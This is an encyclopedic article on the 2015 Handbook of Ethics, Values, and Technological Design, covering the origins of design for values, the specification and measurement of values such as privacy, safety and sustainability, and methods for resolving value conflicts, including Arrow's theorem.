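# The Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design (2015)

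## What the handbook is and where its central idea came from

The *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design* is a reference work of 36 entries and 871 pages, published by Springer in 2015. Its editors are three philosophers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands: Jeroen van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel. The book is about "design for values", the systematic attempt to build morally important values, such as privacy or safety, into a technology throughout its design. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's page on the handbook, its intended readers include ethicists, policy makers and designers, and it aims to help designers foresee and deal with ethical and social problems. Entries appeared online from 2014, before the printed volume, so later authors cite the same chapter as either 2014 or 2015.

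After an introduction by the editors, the book has 35 chapters in four parts.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 3 | Value sensitive design; participatory design; technology assessment |
| Perspectives | 8 | Conflicting values; human operators in large systems; defining and measuring values; design methods; emotions; human capabilities; how technology mediates perception and action; modeling |
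| Values | 11 | Accountability and transparency; democracy and justice; well-being; inclusiveness; presence; privacy; regulation; responsibility; safety; sustainability; trust |
| Domains | 13 | Agricultural biotechnology; architecture; armed forces; economics; engineering; fashion and textiles; health care; information and communication technology; institutions; nanotechnology; nuclear technology; software development; water management |

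Some library catalogues still list an earlier plan of the contents, with different authors and a part called "Theory", a word that is still in the book's subtitle.

In his chapter on agricultural biotechnology, Henk van den Belt finds that no one in the field had yet deliberately attempted design for values. Companies had first pursued simple, profitable traits such as herbicide tolerance. Part of his chapter covers the obstacles such an attempt would have to overcome.

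### The premise that technology is not neutral

Design for values assumes that the ethical consequences of a technology depend on how people design it as well as on how they use it, as Van de Poel (2024) states in *Design for values*, a chapter he wrote for a later handbook. This contradicts an older view of engineering, in which the engineer solves a technical problem to a client's specification and whoever uses the result is responsible for any moral good or harm that follows.

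A Dutch case illustrates the idea. In lecture slides also titled *Design for values*, van de Poel recalls that in 2007 a judge barred the voting computers then in use in the Netherlands. The machines did not guarantee the secrecy of the vote, and their design gave even careful voters and officials no way to check the count independently.

Such an effect can be unintended. Van den Hoven (2007), in *ICT and Value Sensitive Design*, gives an example from mapping software. One algorithm for working out which way water flows across a landscape "fills" every hollow in the terrain, because otherwise it cannot calculate a direction. Many of those hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species that live in few other places. The filled wetlands disappear from the map, and planners who rely on it may build on them. The programmers had not foreseen this, and the planners may not know of it. Van den Hoven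 adds that some local authorities might be glad of the omission, since environmentalists have nothing to protest about if a wetland is not on the map.

It is less clear what it means for a value to be "in" an artefact. Van de Poel mentions two accounts. On the first, a technology embeds a value if people realize that value when they follow the use plan, the way its designers intended it to be used. On the second, it embeds a value if it makes available actions that help to realize it. On either account, the claim is only that good design makes the value more likely to come about.

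The handbook's contributors give different versions of its central idea. Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, in the chapter on value sensitive design, hold that values come into play when particular people use particular features in a particular setting, and are not contained in the technology itself. Andreas Spahn, in the chapter on mediation, presents a theory on which technologies themselves have a kind of "agency". A designer needs only the modest claim about likelihood, which an argument against such agency would not affect.

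### Three traditions behind the idea

Value sensitive design (VSD) is the main forerunner of the handbook's central idea. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Van de Poel dates its beginnings to the 1980s, while Davis and Nathan date its explicit development to the early 1990s. Davis and Nathan were in the first group of doctoral students the founders trained at the University of Washington, but they say they do not speak for the laboratory there.

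A VSD project combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and designers move back and forth among them. In the conceptual investigation, they work out who has a stake in a technology and what the values at issue mean. In the empirical one, they study those people through interviews, surveys or observation. In the technical one, they examine which features help or hinder a value. The method relies heavily on the distinction between direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but do not use it. In an apartment building with security cameras, the guards at the monitors are direct stakeholders, and the residents and visitors on the screen are indirect ones. A designer who consulted only users would hear from the guards but not from the residents or visitors.

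Davis and Nathan offer a comparison to show that it helps to consider values early in design. Two teams built software to encourage employees to share knowledge. The designers of BlueReach treated reputation as an incentive, since people who answer questions in public gain standing. The designers of CodeCOOP, who followed VSD, also asked how the tool might damage a reputation, for instance by exposing someone who asks a silly question, and they explored that risk with prospective users before building it. CodeCOOP's launch apparently went well. BlueReach's launch was disappointing, and its team learned only afterward that people feared embarrassment. The comparison is suggestive, but it is Davis's own, covers only two projects, and doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effects of other differences between the tools.

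Participatory design has a more political origin. *Participatory design that matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) recounts that it arose when managers were bringing computers onto the shop floor. It was meant to strengthen the weaker side in that conflict, the workers and their unions, by helping them influence the change. *Participatory Design and Design for Values* (Van der Velden and Mörtberg, 2014) builds on the Scandinavian branch of this tradition. Future users join the project as co-designers, and the values emerge as users and designers work on a prototype together, without a list of values drawn up beforehand. The guiding principles include equalizing power relations and mutual learning, and Van der Velden and Mörtberg consider the process as important as the product.

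They claim only that the method raises the chance that the result represents the values of its future users. This focus on future users also limits the method. The apartment building's visitors will not use the camera system, so a workshop of future users would leave them out unless somebody had first done the kind of stakeholder analysis that VSD prescribes.

Technology assessment was at first less closely tied to design. Armin Grunwald traces it to the 1960s and after, when the side effects of technical progress, such as those of asbestos, became hard to ignore. He divides the field into three branches. One advises policy makers, especially parliaments, another brings citizens into public debate, and the third tries to shape technologies directly. The third branch, which leads to design for values, starts from what David Collingridge called the control dilemma. People can still change a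 technology early in its life, when they do not know its effects, but changing it has become difficult by the time they do. Constructive technology assessment, a Dutch approach, therefore brings users and affected groups into the development phase, while the choices are still open.

Grunwald's chapter is also the most sobering of the three, because technology assessment had already tried something close to design for values. In 1991 the Association of German Engineers issued a guideline that named eight values for engineers to build into technology, among them safety, health and environmental quality. The guideline became well established in engineering courses but, on Grunwald's account, had little effect on actual development, because the association paid little attention to how engineers should apply it. Another German approach tried to steer technology through the guiding visions that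 developers share, such as the "paperless office". It failed for a similar reason, because nobody turned it into something designers could use in their work. Grunwald also reviewed a decade of ethical debate about nanotechnology. He found only weak evidence that it had changed the research itself, and better evidence that it had changed the public discussion and the priorities of neighbouring fields such as toxicology. He does not conclude that design for values must fail, but his history suggests that if it did, it would be in the step from a list of good values to actual design decisions.

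### How it became a Delft programme

Van den Hoven came to the subject from computer ethics. In 2005 he gave a talk called *Values, design and information technology: the front-loading of ethics* at ETHICOMP, a conference on the social and ethical impact of computing. Front-loading means doing the ethical thinking while architectures, specifications and standards are still under discussion. In the abstract, van den Hoven argued that promises about privacy or patient-centred care stay empty until someone builds them into the systems that hospitals and public offices run on.

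In the 2007 paper, van den Hoven explained where the idea came from and why it was emerging then. Besides Friedman's circle, he credited legal scholars such as Lawrence Lessig, who had observed that software code was coming to regulate people much as law does. He also credited officials at the Dutch and Canadian data protection offices, who saw that lawyers could never check by hand whether every use of personal data was lawful, so the software would have to do it. More broadly, he argued that moral philosophy and computing were converging. Moral philosophers had turned to practical questions in the 1960s and were now starting to ask how to design institutions in which their conclusions could be put into practice. People in computing had at first ignored users, had then learned from failed projects to treat users' needs as constraints, and were beginning to let human values drive research.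 Van den Hoven later called these movements a "design turn" in thinking about values and a "value turn" in engineering design. The paper reads better as a manifesto than as a history, since for the newest phase in computing he cited only one research institute in California and wrote "if I am not mistaken" twice on the same page. In a 2013 chapter he linked value sensitive design with responsible innovation, the effort to weigh social and ethical aspects of a new technology along with the technical and economic ones.

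These papers state firmly that values belong in specifications but explain little about how to put them there. Van de Poel, an engineering ethicist, worked on that question. In 2012 he, van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst published on "moral overload", which means having more obligations than one can meet at once. In 2013 he proposed the values hierarchy, a diagram that links values to design requirements. In his handbook chapter on engineering, he writes that values have probably always played a part in engineering, but implicitly and unsystematically. To change that, he argues, engineers must discover which values matter, translate them into engineering characteristics, choose among options that serve different values to different degrees, and verify that the finished design embodies the values they intended.

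Before the programme had its present name, its institutional home was a joint centre for ethics and technology of the Dutch technical universities. Van den Hoven was the centre's founding scientific director from 2007 to 2013, according to Stanford HAI's *Jeroen van den Hoven* profile. The Delft Design for Values Institute came later. In December 2022 it announced a second term, for 2023 to 2027, with van de Poel succeeding van den Hoven as scientific director (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2022). If the first term was as long, the institute dates from about 2018, some three years after the handbook. In that case, the editors whom the institute describes as its researchers joined it after the book was published.

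Five of TU Delft's eight faculties take part in the institute, which aims for every engineer the university trains to eventually be able to design for values and account for their choices. Teaching has therefore become a larger part of its work. *Introduction* (Rocco, Thomas and Novas, 2022) presents a fourteen-chapter volume for teachers of design that grew out of a 2020 Delft workshop. The institute remains active, with a *Design for Values Impact Day* (2026) on housing and the built environment.

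The glossary in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* describes design for values as an approach developed at TU Delft. Van de Poel uses the term slightly differently, as an umbrella for VSD, privacy-by-design and several other methods from elsewhere. The handbook fits van de Poel's usage better, because its opening part covers three traditions that began outside Delft.

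### Does use decide, and is design the right remedy?

In a 2007 article on ethics and technology design, Albrechtslund objected to the premise itself. He argued that people put artefacts to uses no designer foresaw, so use, rather than design, determines which values a technology realizes. In a case Davis and Nathan discuss, for example, agencies for homeless young people hand out a printed sheet with the times and places of their services. An online version would reach more of the people who need it, but it would also tell abusive parents, pimps and drug dealers where to find these young people. In the chapter on the armed forces, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjef Orbons point out that people deliberately counteract the values built into non-lethal weapons and military robots once the equipment is in the field.

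Van de Poel grants that there is "certainly some truth" in the objection, since design choices do not fully determine what users do. He replies that they do determine which actions are open to users, and so help some values and obstruct others. This reply seems sufficient for the voting computers, whose design ruled out an independent count, but it is weaker where an adversary is at work. The homeless-youth case supports both sides, because the researchers identified the danger by imagining the online sheet in use, before anyone had built it.

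This concession means that designers cannot hope to finish the job at the design stage. Van de Poel accepts this too, and wants them to try prototypes in unintended uses and to keep watching products after release. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, shows why. People felt that it intruded on them even when it was not recording, so designers had to consider privacy in a shared space as well as information about people.

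The other objection is that design for values invites technological fixes, meaning technical answers to problems that are really social or moral. Van de Poel replies that there may be nothing wrong with a fix if it does solve a moral problem and that problem is the right one to solve. But he concedes that fixes often have unintended consequences. For example, an appliance that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people may run it more and cancel the saving. He also concedes that a focus on technology can draw attention to the problems that engineers are able to solve.

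A broad notion of design partly answers this worry. Van den Hoven describes a video link between firefighters and an emergency medical centre. The equipment worked well, but tests showed that doctors and firefighters disagreed about what the firefighters should do at the scene. He proposes analysing the values on both sides beforehand and writing protocols, which count as design even though they are not devices. The handbook also has a chapter on institutions, in which Seumas Miller treats an anti-corruption system for police forces as something to design. The worry is harder to answer when the best course is to build nothing. A team commissioned to deliver a product is badly placed to recommend that, and a parliament with good advice from technology assessment is better placed to decide it.

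## From a value to a design requirement: privacy, safety and sustainability

### Whose values count

Before a team translates a value into requirements, someone has to choose it. Vermaas, Hekkert and colleagues (2014), in *Design Methods in Design for Values*, sort design methods by who makes that choice. In user-driven methods the users bring in the values, and in designer-driven methods the clients and designers do. Their chapter discusses two designer-driven methods in detail: Vision in Product design, a general method, and Social Implication Design, for products that counteract social problems. They find that the values existing methods serve are mostly not moral ones, though some are in particular cases. Designers who follow Vision in Product design embrace freedom, responsibility and authenticity in their work, but their products do not necessarily embody these values.

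Vermaas and colleagues argue that once people recognize design as design for moral values, the designer becomes responsible for the product's moral values and should make them transparent to clients and users. Transparency is a modest duty. It allows clients to refuse a design and buyers to decline the product, but it does little for indirect stakeholders, who neither commission the product nor buy it. It also does not show that the designer chose the right values.

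Critics have attacked the approach on this last point from opposite sides. Noëmi Manders-Huits, who co-wrote the design-methods chapter, objected in 2011 that it lacks a moral foundation for deciding which values should count. Alan Borning and Michael Muller objected in 2012 that it relies too much on universal values. Van de Poel suspects that both complaints arise because designers work among people who disagree about values and nobody is certain which moral theory is correct. He concludes that the approach should not commit to one theory.

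This is a good reason not to pick a theory, but designers still need some way to tell a moral value from a strong preference. Van de Poel notes that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers therefore cannot simply accept what stakeholders say they value, but he does not want designers or their clients to decide alone either. He proposes that the people involved examine the values in a collective moral deliberation.

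He said more about justification in a lecture, which the Delft Design for Values Institute summarized in *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). One argues for a value by referring to other values. Privacy, for example, may be important because it is arguably a precondition for moral autonomy. Such reasoning ends either at a value for which nobody can give a further argument or in a network of values that support one another. A network would suit an approach without a single theory, but if only one community accepts the network, Borning and Muller's objection applies again.

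### Three meanings of privacy

People who agree that privacy matters may still want different systems. Designers therefore need a conceptualization, an account of what the value means that is largely independent of the specific case. Van de Poel shows how much a design depends on this account by applying three conceptions of informational privacy (the privacy of data about people) to an e-health app.

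If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can, store the data anonymously where possible and delete it after some time. If privacy is control, users must be free to decide what to share, with whom and for what purposes, after learning how others will use the data. The app then needs an interface in which users can make and revise these decisions, and a database that records them. Helen Nissenbaum conceives of privacy as contextual integrity, which depends on the norms of particular settings. Patients usually expect a doctor to see their medical records, for example, but would object if their employer did. The app's designers must then establish such norms beforehand and build them into how it regulates the flow of data.

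These designs can conflict. A record of every sharing decision adds personal data that a designer aiming for secrecy would rather not hold. A user who agrees to send test results to an employer has exercised control, but the norms of medical care might still rule out the transfer, since employees may not feel free to refuse.

A team can also adopt a conception of a value without noticing. In an example from Nissenbaum, quoted by the Delft Design for Values Institute, the designers of a hospital records system try to protect privacy by letting only authorized staff open particular fields. A critic who understands privacy as control over one's own information would give only the patient access by default. Neither side has made a technical error, and the designers could have had this argument before writing any software.

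In the handbook's privacy chapter, Martijn Warnier, Francien Dechesne and Frances Brazier describe privacy broadly, as the right to be left alone and to be free of surveillance. They show how difficult it is to protect through examples ranging from smart meters to electronic health records. A smart meter records only electricity use, but frequent readings can reveal when a household is at home.

### The values hierarchy

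The next step is specification, which means translating a value into norms and design requirements for a particular context. Van de Poel does this with a values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms below them and requirements at the bottom. In the 2018 lecture he used the example of housing for laying hens, where the value is animal welfare. Two norms that serve this value are that hens should have enough living space and that laying nests should be present. The norm about space leads to requirements such as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

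Designers can build the hierarchy from the top down, by asking what the value demands in this context, or from the bottom up, by asking what an existing requirement is for. Working upward can reveal norms and values that nobody had stated. For example, an engineer who finds the figure of 450 cm² in an old specification could trace it back to the concern for living space.

A design requirement cannot be deduced from a value alone. To get from animal welfare to 450 cm², a designer has to know about hens and farming, and then judge how much space is enough. Another designer could accept the value and reject the number. The steps up, from requirement to value, take less knowledge of the field because they involve asking for reasons.

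Logic does not settle whether a specification is adequate, so designers have to judge it by its purpose. Each requirement should serve the norm above it, and meeting all the requirements together should amount, in that context, to respecting the value. The hen-housing figures do well on the first criterion, because a hen is better off with a guaranteed minimum of floor space than without one. They do less well on the second, because 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and anyone who thinks welfare includes natural behaviour would say the list leaves out most of that behaviour.

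The writer for the Delft Design for Values Institute made a related criticism. Van de Poel had stressed in the lecture that designers must choose among conceptions of a value, but his diagram went straight from the value to the norms. The writer proposed a fourth level for the conception, since different conceptions of animal welfare might lead to different norms. This level would also help when stakeholders draw their own hierarchies and compare them, another use van de Poel suggested. The comparison shows whether people disagree about what the value means, about a norm or requirement, or about how to trade one value against another.

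Someone in the audience asked whether a person who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel acknowledged that the choice of what to design is morally important, but said that his approach does not cover it, so the hierarchy is useful only after somebody has decided what to build.

### Can anyone measure a value?

To compare two hen houses on animal welfare, designers must also make the value measurable, which is called operationalization. In the handbook's chapter on defining and measuring values, Peter Kroes and van de Poel compare operationalization with measuring physical quantities and find an important difference.

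A mercury thermometer works well in a pan of water but badly in a single drop, which holds too little heat to warm the mercury, so the thermometer shows the temperature of the surroundings. Physicists can explain when and why the thermometer fails because temperature belongs to a network of well-tested theories and procedures. Moral values have no such network, so using floor area to measure welfare relies on a further value judgment about what should count as a measure of welfare. Kroes and van de Poel call this a second-order value judgment and argue that such judgments seriously undermine any claim to measure values objectively.

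The problem is mainly one of validity, meaning whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to. Two inspectors with a tape measure will agree on the floor area of a cage, but they may both be wrong to treat it as a measure of animal welfare.

Arithmetic can give a false impression of precision. Van de Poel (2015), in *Design for Values in Engineering*, considers how to fit values into quality function deployment, a method for translating customers' wishes into engineering characteristics. One step divides a company's target score by its current score, both on a scale from 1 to 5. He points out in a note that this division may not be legitimate because the scale only ranks, so a product that scores 4 is better than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as good.

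Kroes and van de Poel think that technical codes and standards can help engineers reach a reasonable consensus on how to measure values, so they do not conclude that such measurement is arbitrary. For example, an American standard sorts refrigerants into safety classes, so engineers do not each have to invent a measure. A code also puts the value judgment in writing, where others can criticize it. But a code reflects the views of the people who wrote it, and it may not fit a new technology. Van de Poel notes that safety specifications for plastic and composite vessels are quite different from those for steel ones.

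### Safety

Engineers can count accidents and estimate their probability, so safety might seem the easiest value to measure. The handbook's safety chapter, by Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, compares safety engineering with probabilistic risk analysis as ways of designing for safety.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains simple principles that safety engineering relies on. Inherent safety means removing a hazard instead of containing it, for example by building with fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool. A safety factor is the ratio between the largest load a structure can bear and the largest load expected in practice, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the expected maximum. A safety margin is an added amount, such as the minimum distance between aircraft. Engineers also place independent barriers one behind another, so that if one fails, the next is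 still intact. In the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, a copper canister encloses the waste, a layer of clay surrounds the canister, and both lie in deep rock.

In probabilistic risk analysis, engineers identify the chains of events that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of the individual events. Suppose a plant's pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the plant loses both pumps about once in 100,000 years. Such figures help engineers see which part of a design most needs improvement and where spending would improve safety the most.

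The result depends on having the right probabilities and a complete list of failures. As van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, observe, matters become more complicated when engineers do not know all the ways in which a system can fail. Hansson gives several reasons why they often don't have what they need:

- Test data on a material may fit more than one statistical distribution. The distributions agree about ordinary values but can differ greatly about rare extremes, where structures fail.
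- People react to new designs in ways that nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, have driven faster or braked later.
- It is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

A safety factor gives some protection against an overload, a weak batch of steel or a mistaken theory, without anyone having to know which of them will occur.

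Hansson imagines a ship that a probabilistic analysis has shown to be almost unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, and the same money could save more lives elsewhere. He argues that a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result would be disastrous. The *Titanic* had lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its owners trusted its watertight compartments.

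This argument is persuasive about lifeboats, but it sets no obvious limit on how many barriers to add, since any calculation may be wrong and any ship could carry one more. To decide where to stop, an engineer needs some estimate of what each barrier achieves, and probabilistic analysis can help. In an earlier article, *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson found it particularly useful for setting priorities and evaluating the effects of safety measures.

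In the handbook, Doorn and Hansson therefore treat the two methods as complementary. Probabilistic analysis works better when engineers have meaningful probability estimates for most of the major events, while safety engineering principles are better suited to uncertainties that cannot be quantified. Many design tasks call for both. The comparison supports what Kroes and van de Poel say about measurement, because if safety includes protection against the engineers' own mistakes, a lower calculated risk is not enough to show that a design is safer. It also supports what they say about codes, since engineers have written elaborate systems of safety factors into their standards even though no experiment could show that 2, for example, is the correct factor for a bridge.

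### Sustainability

Wever and Vogtländer (2014), in *Design for the Value of Sustainability*, want designers to combine high value for the customer with a low environmental burden over the product's whole life. The usual way to measure that burden is life cycle assessment, which covers materials, manufacture, transport, use and disposal.

Wever and Vogtländer present a "fast track" version for designers, which works much like a cost estimate. The designer lists the amounts, multiplies each by a factor from a table, and adds up the results. *Eco-efficient Value Creation* (Vogtländer, Mestre and colleagues, 2023), a textbook that Wever co-authored, gives a simple example in which the factors are "eco-costs" in euros.

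| Item | Amount | Eco-cost per unit | Eco-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.8 kg | €0.49 | €0.392 |
| Polypropylene | 0.3 kg | €1.02 | €0.306 |
| Chrome plating | 0.2 m² | €2.28 | €0.456 |
| Sea transport | 21 tonne-km | €0.0052 | €0.109 |
| Electricity in use | 3.6 kWh | €0.109 | €0.392 |
| Landfill | 1.1 kg | €0.118 | €0.130 |
| **Total** | | | **€1.785** |

The chrome plating is the largest item, and dropping it would cut the total by about a quarter. Vogtländer and colleagues warn that life cycle assessments are not very accurate and that differences below 30% are mostly not relevant. That rule may be too strict for a redesign that changes one item, because any errors in the other items are the same for both designs.

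An eco-cost is the cost of preventing pollution, rather than the cost of the damage it does. To calculate it, analysts rank the measures that could reduce a pollutant in the European Union by their cost per kilogram. They then add measures, cheapest first, until emissions would fall to a "no-effect level". The last and most expensive measure needed sets the eco-cost of every kilogram. For carbon dioxide, the no-effect level is the point at which emissions and natural absorption balance, with warming of at most 2 °C, and the last measure needed is replacing coal-fired power stations with offshore wind farms. In the 2012 figures, this gave carbon dioxide an eco-cost of €0.135 per kilogram, compared with €34 for fine dust.

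The more common indicators start from damage, and a panel of experts assigns weights to compare different kinds, such as acidification and global warming. Eco-costs are all in euros, so a designer can add them directly. Vogtländer and colleagues see the absence of "subjective" weighting as an advantage of the method.

Calculating eco-costs still involves value judgments, but at an earlier stage. Someone had to choose the limit of 2 °C, and a stricter limit could require more expensive measures, which would give carbon dioxide more weight relative to other pollutants. A pollutant that is cheap to prevent also gets a low eco-cost, however much harm it does. The 2012 figures did not cover social equity, which Wever and Vogtländer include in sustainability. Measures for low wages, child labour and safety at work were still in preparation.

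Vogtländer and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of each kind of indicator, including their own. The carbon footprint is simple but leaves out other pollutants, damage-based scores depend on many assumptions, and eco-costs do not draw attention to the need to consume less. They suggest that designers might calculate all three and see whether the conclusion changes. This is a practical response to the problem Kroes and van de Poel raise, because if one design does better than another on every indicator, designers can choose it without first agreeing on which indicator is right.

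### Checking the finished design

The last of the four challenges in van de Poel's engineering chapter is to verify that a design embodies the intended values. A team can easily check that each hen has the required 450 cm². To check that the design supports animal welfare, it has to find out whether the hens fare well, which takes a measure of welfare that doesn't simply repeat the requirements.

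Van de Poel suggests, as one test, checking whether a prototype realizes the value when people use it as its designers intended. Even a successful test may not be conclusive, because requirements often apply to components, whereas a value such as sustainability depends on the whole system. An example came up in the discussion after his 2018 lecture. Each efficient light bulb met its requirements, but people installed more lamps, and energy use rebounded.

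In 2024 van de Poel wrote that there were "currently no good methods" for validating whether a design embeds the intended values. He also saw few good examples of projects that had addressed several values from start to finish and had then been systematically evaluated. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, make validation part of their research question and propose to develop tools for it.

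Van de Poel considers the gap especially important because many approaches now have names like "privacy-by-design" and "safe-by-design". Without validation, it is very hard to judge whether they achieve what their names imply. He suggests saying "design for privacy" rather than "privacy-by-design", since no design will resolve every privacy issue.

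## How the handbook deals with conflicts between values

A team that has made several values measurable will often find that no option is best on all of them. Van de Poel wrote the handbook's chapter on this problem, and his 2024 overview still lists dealing with it as a separate step in design for values.

### What counts as a value conflict

On van de Poel's definition, designers face a value conflict when three conditions hold:

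- They must choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
- At least two values select different options as best.
- No value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other.

If one value did trump the rest, designers could rank the options on that value and use the others only to break ties.

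One example in the handbook is a car designer who cares about both safety and freedom. The designer can choose an ordinary seat belt, an automatic one that keeps the car from starting until the driver wears it, or one with an irritating warning noise. The automatic belt is the safest of the three, while the ordinary one leaves the driver the most freedom.

A moral dilemma is a harder case. The philosopher Bernard Williams described it as a situation in which a person ought to do one thing, ought to do another, and cannot do both. The seat belt designer may not face a moral dilemma. The automatic belt is best for safety, but it doesn't follow that the designer ought to choose it, because what someone ought to do depends on every relevant consideration. It is also debatable whether people are always obliged to choose whatever produces the most value.

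### Arrow's theorem, with values in place of voters

Engineers have many methods for dealing with a value conflict by scoring each option on each value and combining the scores. Van de Poel, following the philosopher Maarten Franssen, argues that these methods face the same limits that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 for combining people's preferences into one ranking.

Suppose that *n* values each rank *m* options from best to worst, with ties allowed. If there are at least two values and at least three options, no method of turning these rankings into an overall ranking can satisfy all five of the following conditions:

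- **Collective rationality.** The overall ranking includes every option and is transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works whatever the individual rankings are.
- **Pareto principle.** If every value ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each value ranks those two, and not on any third option.
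- **No dictator.** No single value fixes the overall ranking regardless of the others.

The theorem applies to values because its proof uses only the rankings, regardless of whether they come from voters or values.

As an illustration, take three invented designs and three values:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Privacy | B | C | A |
| Sustainability | C | A | B |

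If the team compares the designs in pairs and prefers the one that does better on most of the values, A beats B on safety and sustainability, B beats C on safety and privacy, and C beats A on privacy and sustainability. Every design loses to another, so there is no best one.

Adding up points avoids the cycle but violates independence. Suppose design A is better than design B on safety but worse on the other two values. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 5 to 4. The team then considers two more designs, C and D, and awards four points for first place down to one for last. The order on safety is now A, C, D, B, and on each of the other values it is B, A, C, D. A now wins by 10 to 9, although nothing about A or B has changed. Weighting the values doesn't solve the problem, since giving a value double weight is like counting it twice.

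Arrow's conditions allow only rankings, so one way out is to measure more. Van de Poel names three kinds of measurement that would make an overall ranking possible:

- **Ratio measurability.** Each value has a scale with a true zero, like length, so that one option can score twice as high as another.
- **Unit commensurability.** The values have interval scales, on which differences are meaningful, and these scales share a unit. Designers can then compare a gain in safety with a loss of freedom.
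- **Level commensurability.** The values share a ranking of levels, so designers can judge that one belt's safety is worse than another belt's freedom.

Interval scales without a common unit are not enough, and ratio scales are enough only if no score can be negative. Franssen doubts that anyone can measure values on ratio scales. In practice, then, designers have to assume some form of commensurability, which many people deny when they say that two values cannot be compared.

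The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a similar way around the problem in voting, in which people grade the options instead of ranking them and the option with the highest median grade wins. This fails if people have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. A design team that graded options on each value would therefore have to decide whether "good" safety is equivalent to "good" freedom, which again requires level commensurability.

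### How much does the theorem restrict designers?

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral values. A voter could have ranked the options differently, but a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, so she saw no reason to require a method that works for every possible ranking. Van de Poel partly agrees. Nobody can choose to rank the ordinary seat belt as the safest, for example, and he accepts that the theorem rules out a general procedure but not a solution to a particular case.

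Other theorems reach similar results for a single set of rankings, but only with an extra condition called neutrality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neutrality requires the same verdict on any two pairs of options that show the same pattern of rankings. Designers have good reason to reject this condition, because when one option is safer and the other leaves more freedom, it should matter whether the difference in safety is a bruise or a death.

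*Impossible by design?* (McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan, 2017) reviews a dispute among engineers about where the theorem applies. George Hazelrigg and Franssen apply it to any decision with several criteria or several decision makers, whereas Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson hold that combining criteria is fundamentally different from combining people's preferences. McComb and his co-authors think that the theorem no longer applies once a team agrees on its criteria, but that is true only if the team also agrees on a common scale. The team in the illustration above could agree on all three rankings and still have a cycle.

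McComb and his co-authors also tested how often voting rules break Arrow's conditions in practice. They asked 51 students to rate 3D-printed mugs, discarded the data of 15 who rated two identical mugs too differently, and used the rest to simulate teams of 3 to 15 people choosing among three to six designs. Copeland's rule, which gives an option a point for each pairwise win and subtracts one for each defeat, performed best. It met the conditions in 66.6% of the simulated cases, compared with 15.1% when the preferences were random. An earlier study by Clive Dym and colleagues found that adding up points by rank violates Arrow's independence condition, but that this rarely affects the top-ranked options.

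The realistic preferences did much better than the random ones because the team members had similar tastes, so these results are reassuring for teams like that. They are less reassuring about values, because designers turn to van de Poel's chapter when their values conflict over which option is best, and so cannot count on as much agreement.

### Three methods that look for the best option

Van de Poel examines six methods. The first three each assume some form of commensurability, and so avoid the theorem.

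**Cost-benefit analysis** expresses everything in money. For goods without a market price, analysts may ask people what they would pay, a technique called contingent valuation. The answers depend on the question, since people typically say they would pay less to keep a piece of nature than they would accept for losing it. Money is also a poor measure of benefit, because an extra €100 means more to someone with €100 than to someone with €10,100.

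The choice of discount rate, which converts future benefits into present value, can decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis. For example, a benefit worth €1 million in 100 years is worth about €138,000 today at a rate of 2%, but only about €7,600 at 5%. The philosopher Joseph Raz raised a deeper objection, arguing that some values can't be traded for money at all and that someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum has misunderstood friendship.

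In **direct trade-offs**, designers decide how much of one value makes up for a loss of another without expressing either in money. For instance, they might decide how much extra flammability they would accept in a refrigerant to reduce its warming effect by a given amount. This method requires interval scales and a common unit, and it is hard to see what a unit of freedom would be. The rate of exchange may also vary, since an improvement in safety is worth more in a dangerous car than in a safe one. People also regard some trade-offs as taboo. Van de Poel suggests that this may be because a moral obligation sets a minimum for the value, and trades are unacceptable below that minimum but may be acceptable above it.

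**Maximin** selects the option whose worst score is the least bad. The ordinary seat belt probably does worst on safety and the automatic one on freedom, so the designer compares those two scores. If the automatic belt's score on freedom is worse, the ordinary belt is preferred, and the designer then compares it with the belt that has a warning noise. Maximin requires only level commensurability, but the comparisons are difficult, and more options require more of them.

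Maximin can also lead to strange choices. Suppose a seat belt scores worse on safety than on freedom. Designers using maximin would reject any less safe version, however small the loss in safety and however large the gain in the driver's freedom. The method makes most sense when designers mainly want to avoid a very poor result on any value.

### Three methods that do not

The other three methods don't produce a complete ranking, so they don't meet Arrow's condition of collective rationality. Two of them were used in the search for a new refrigerant.

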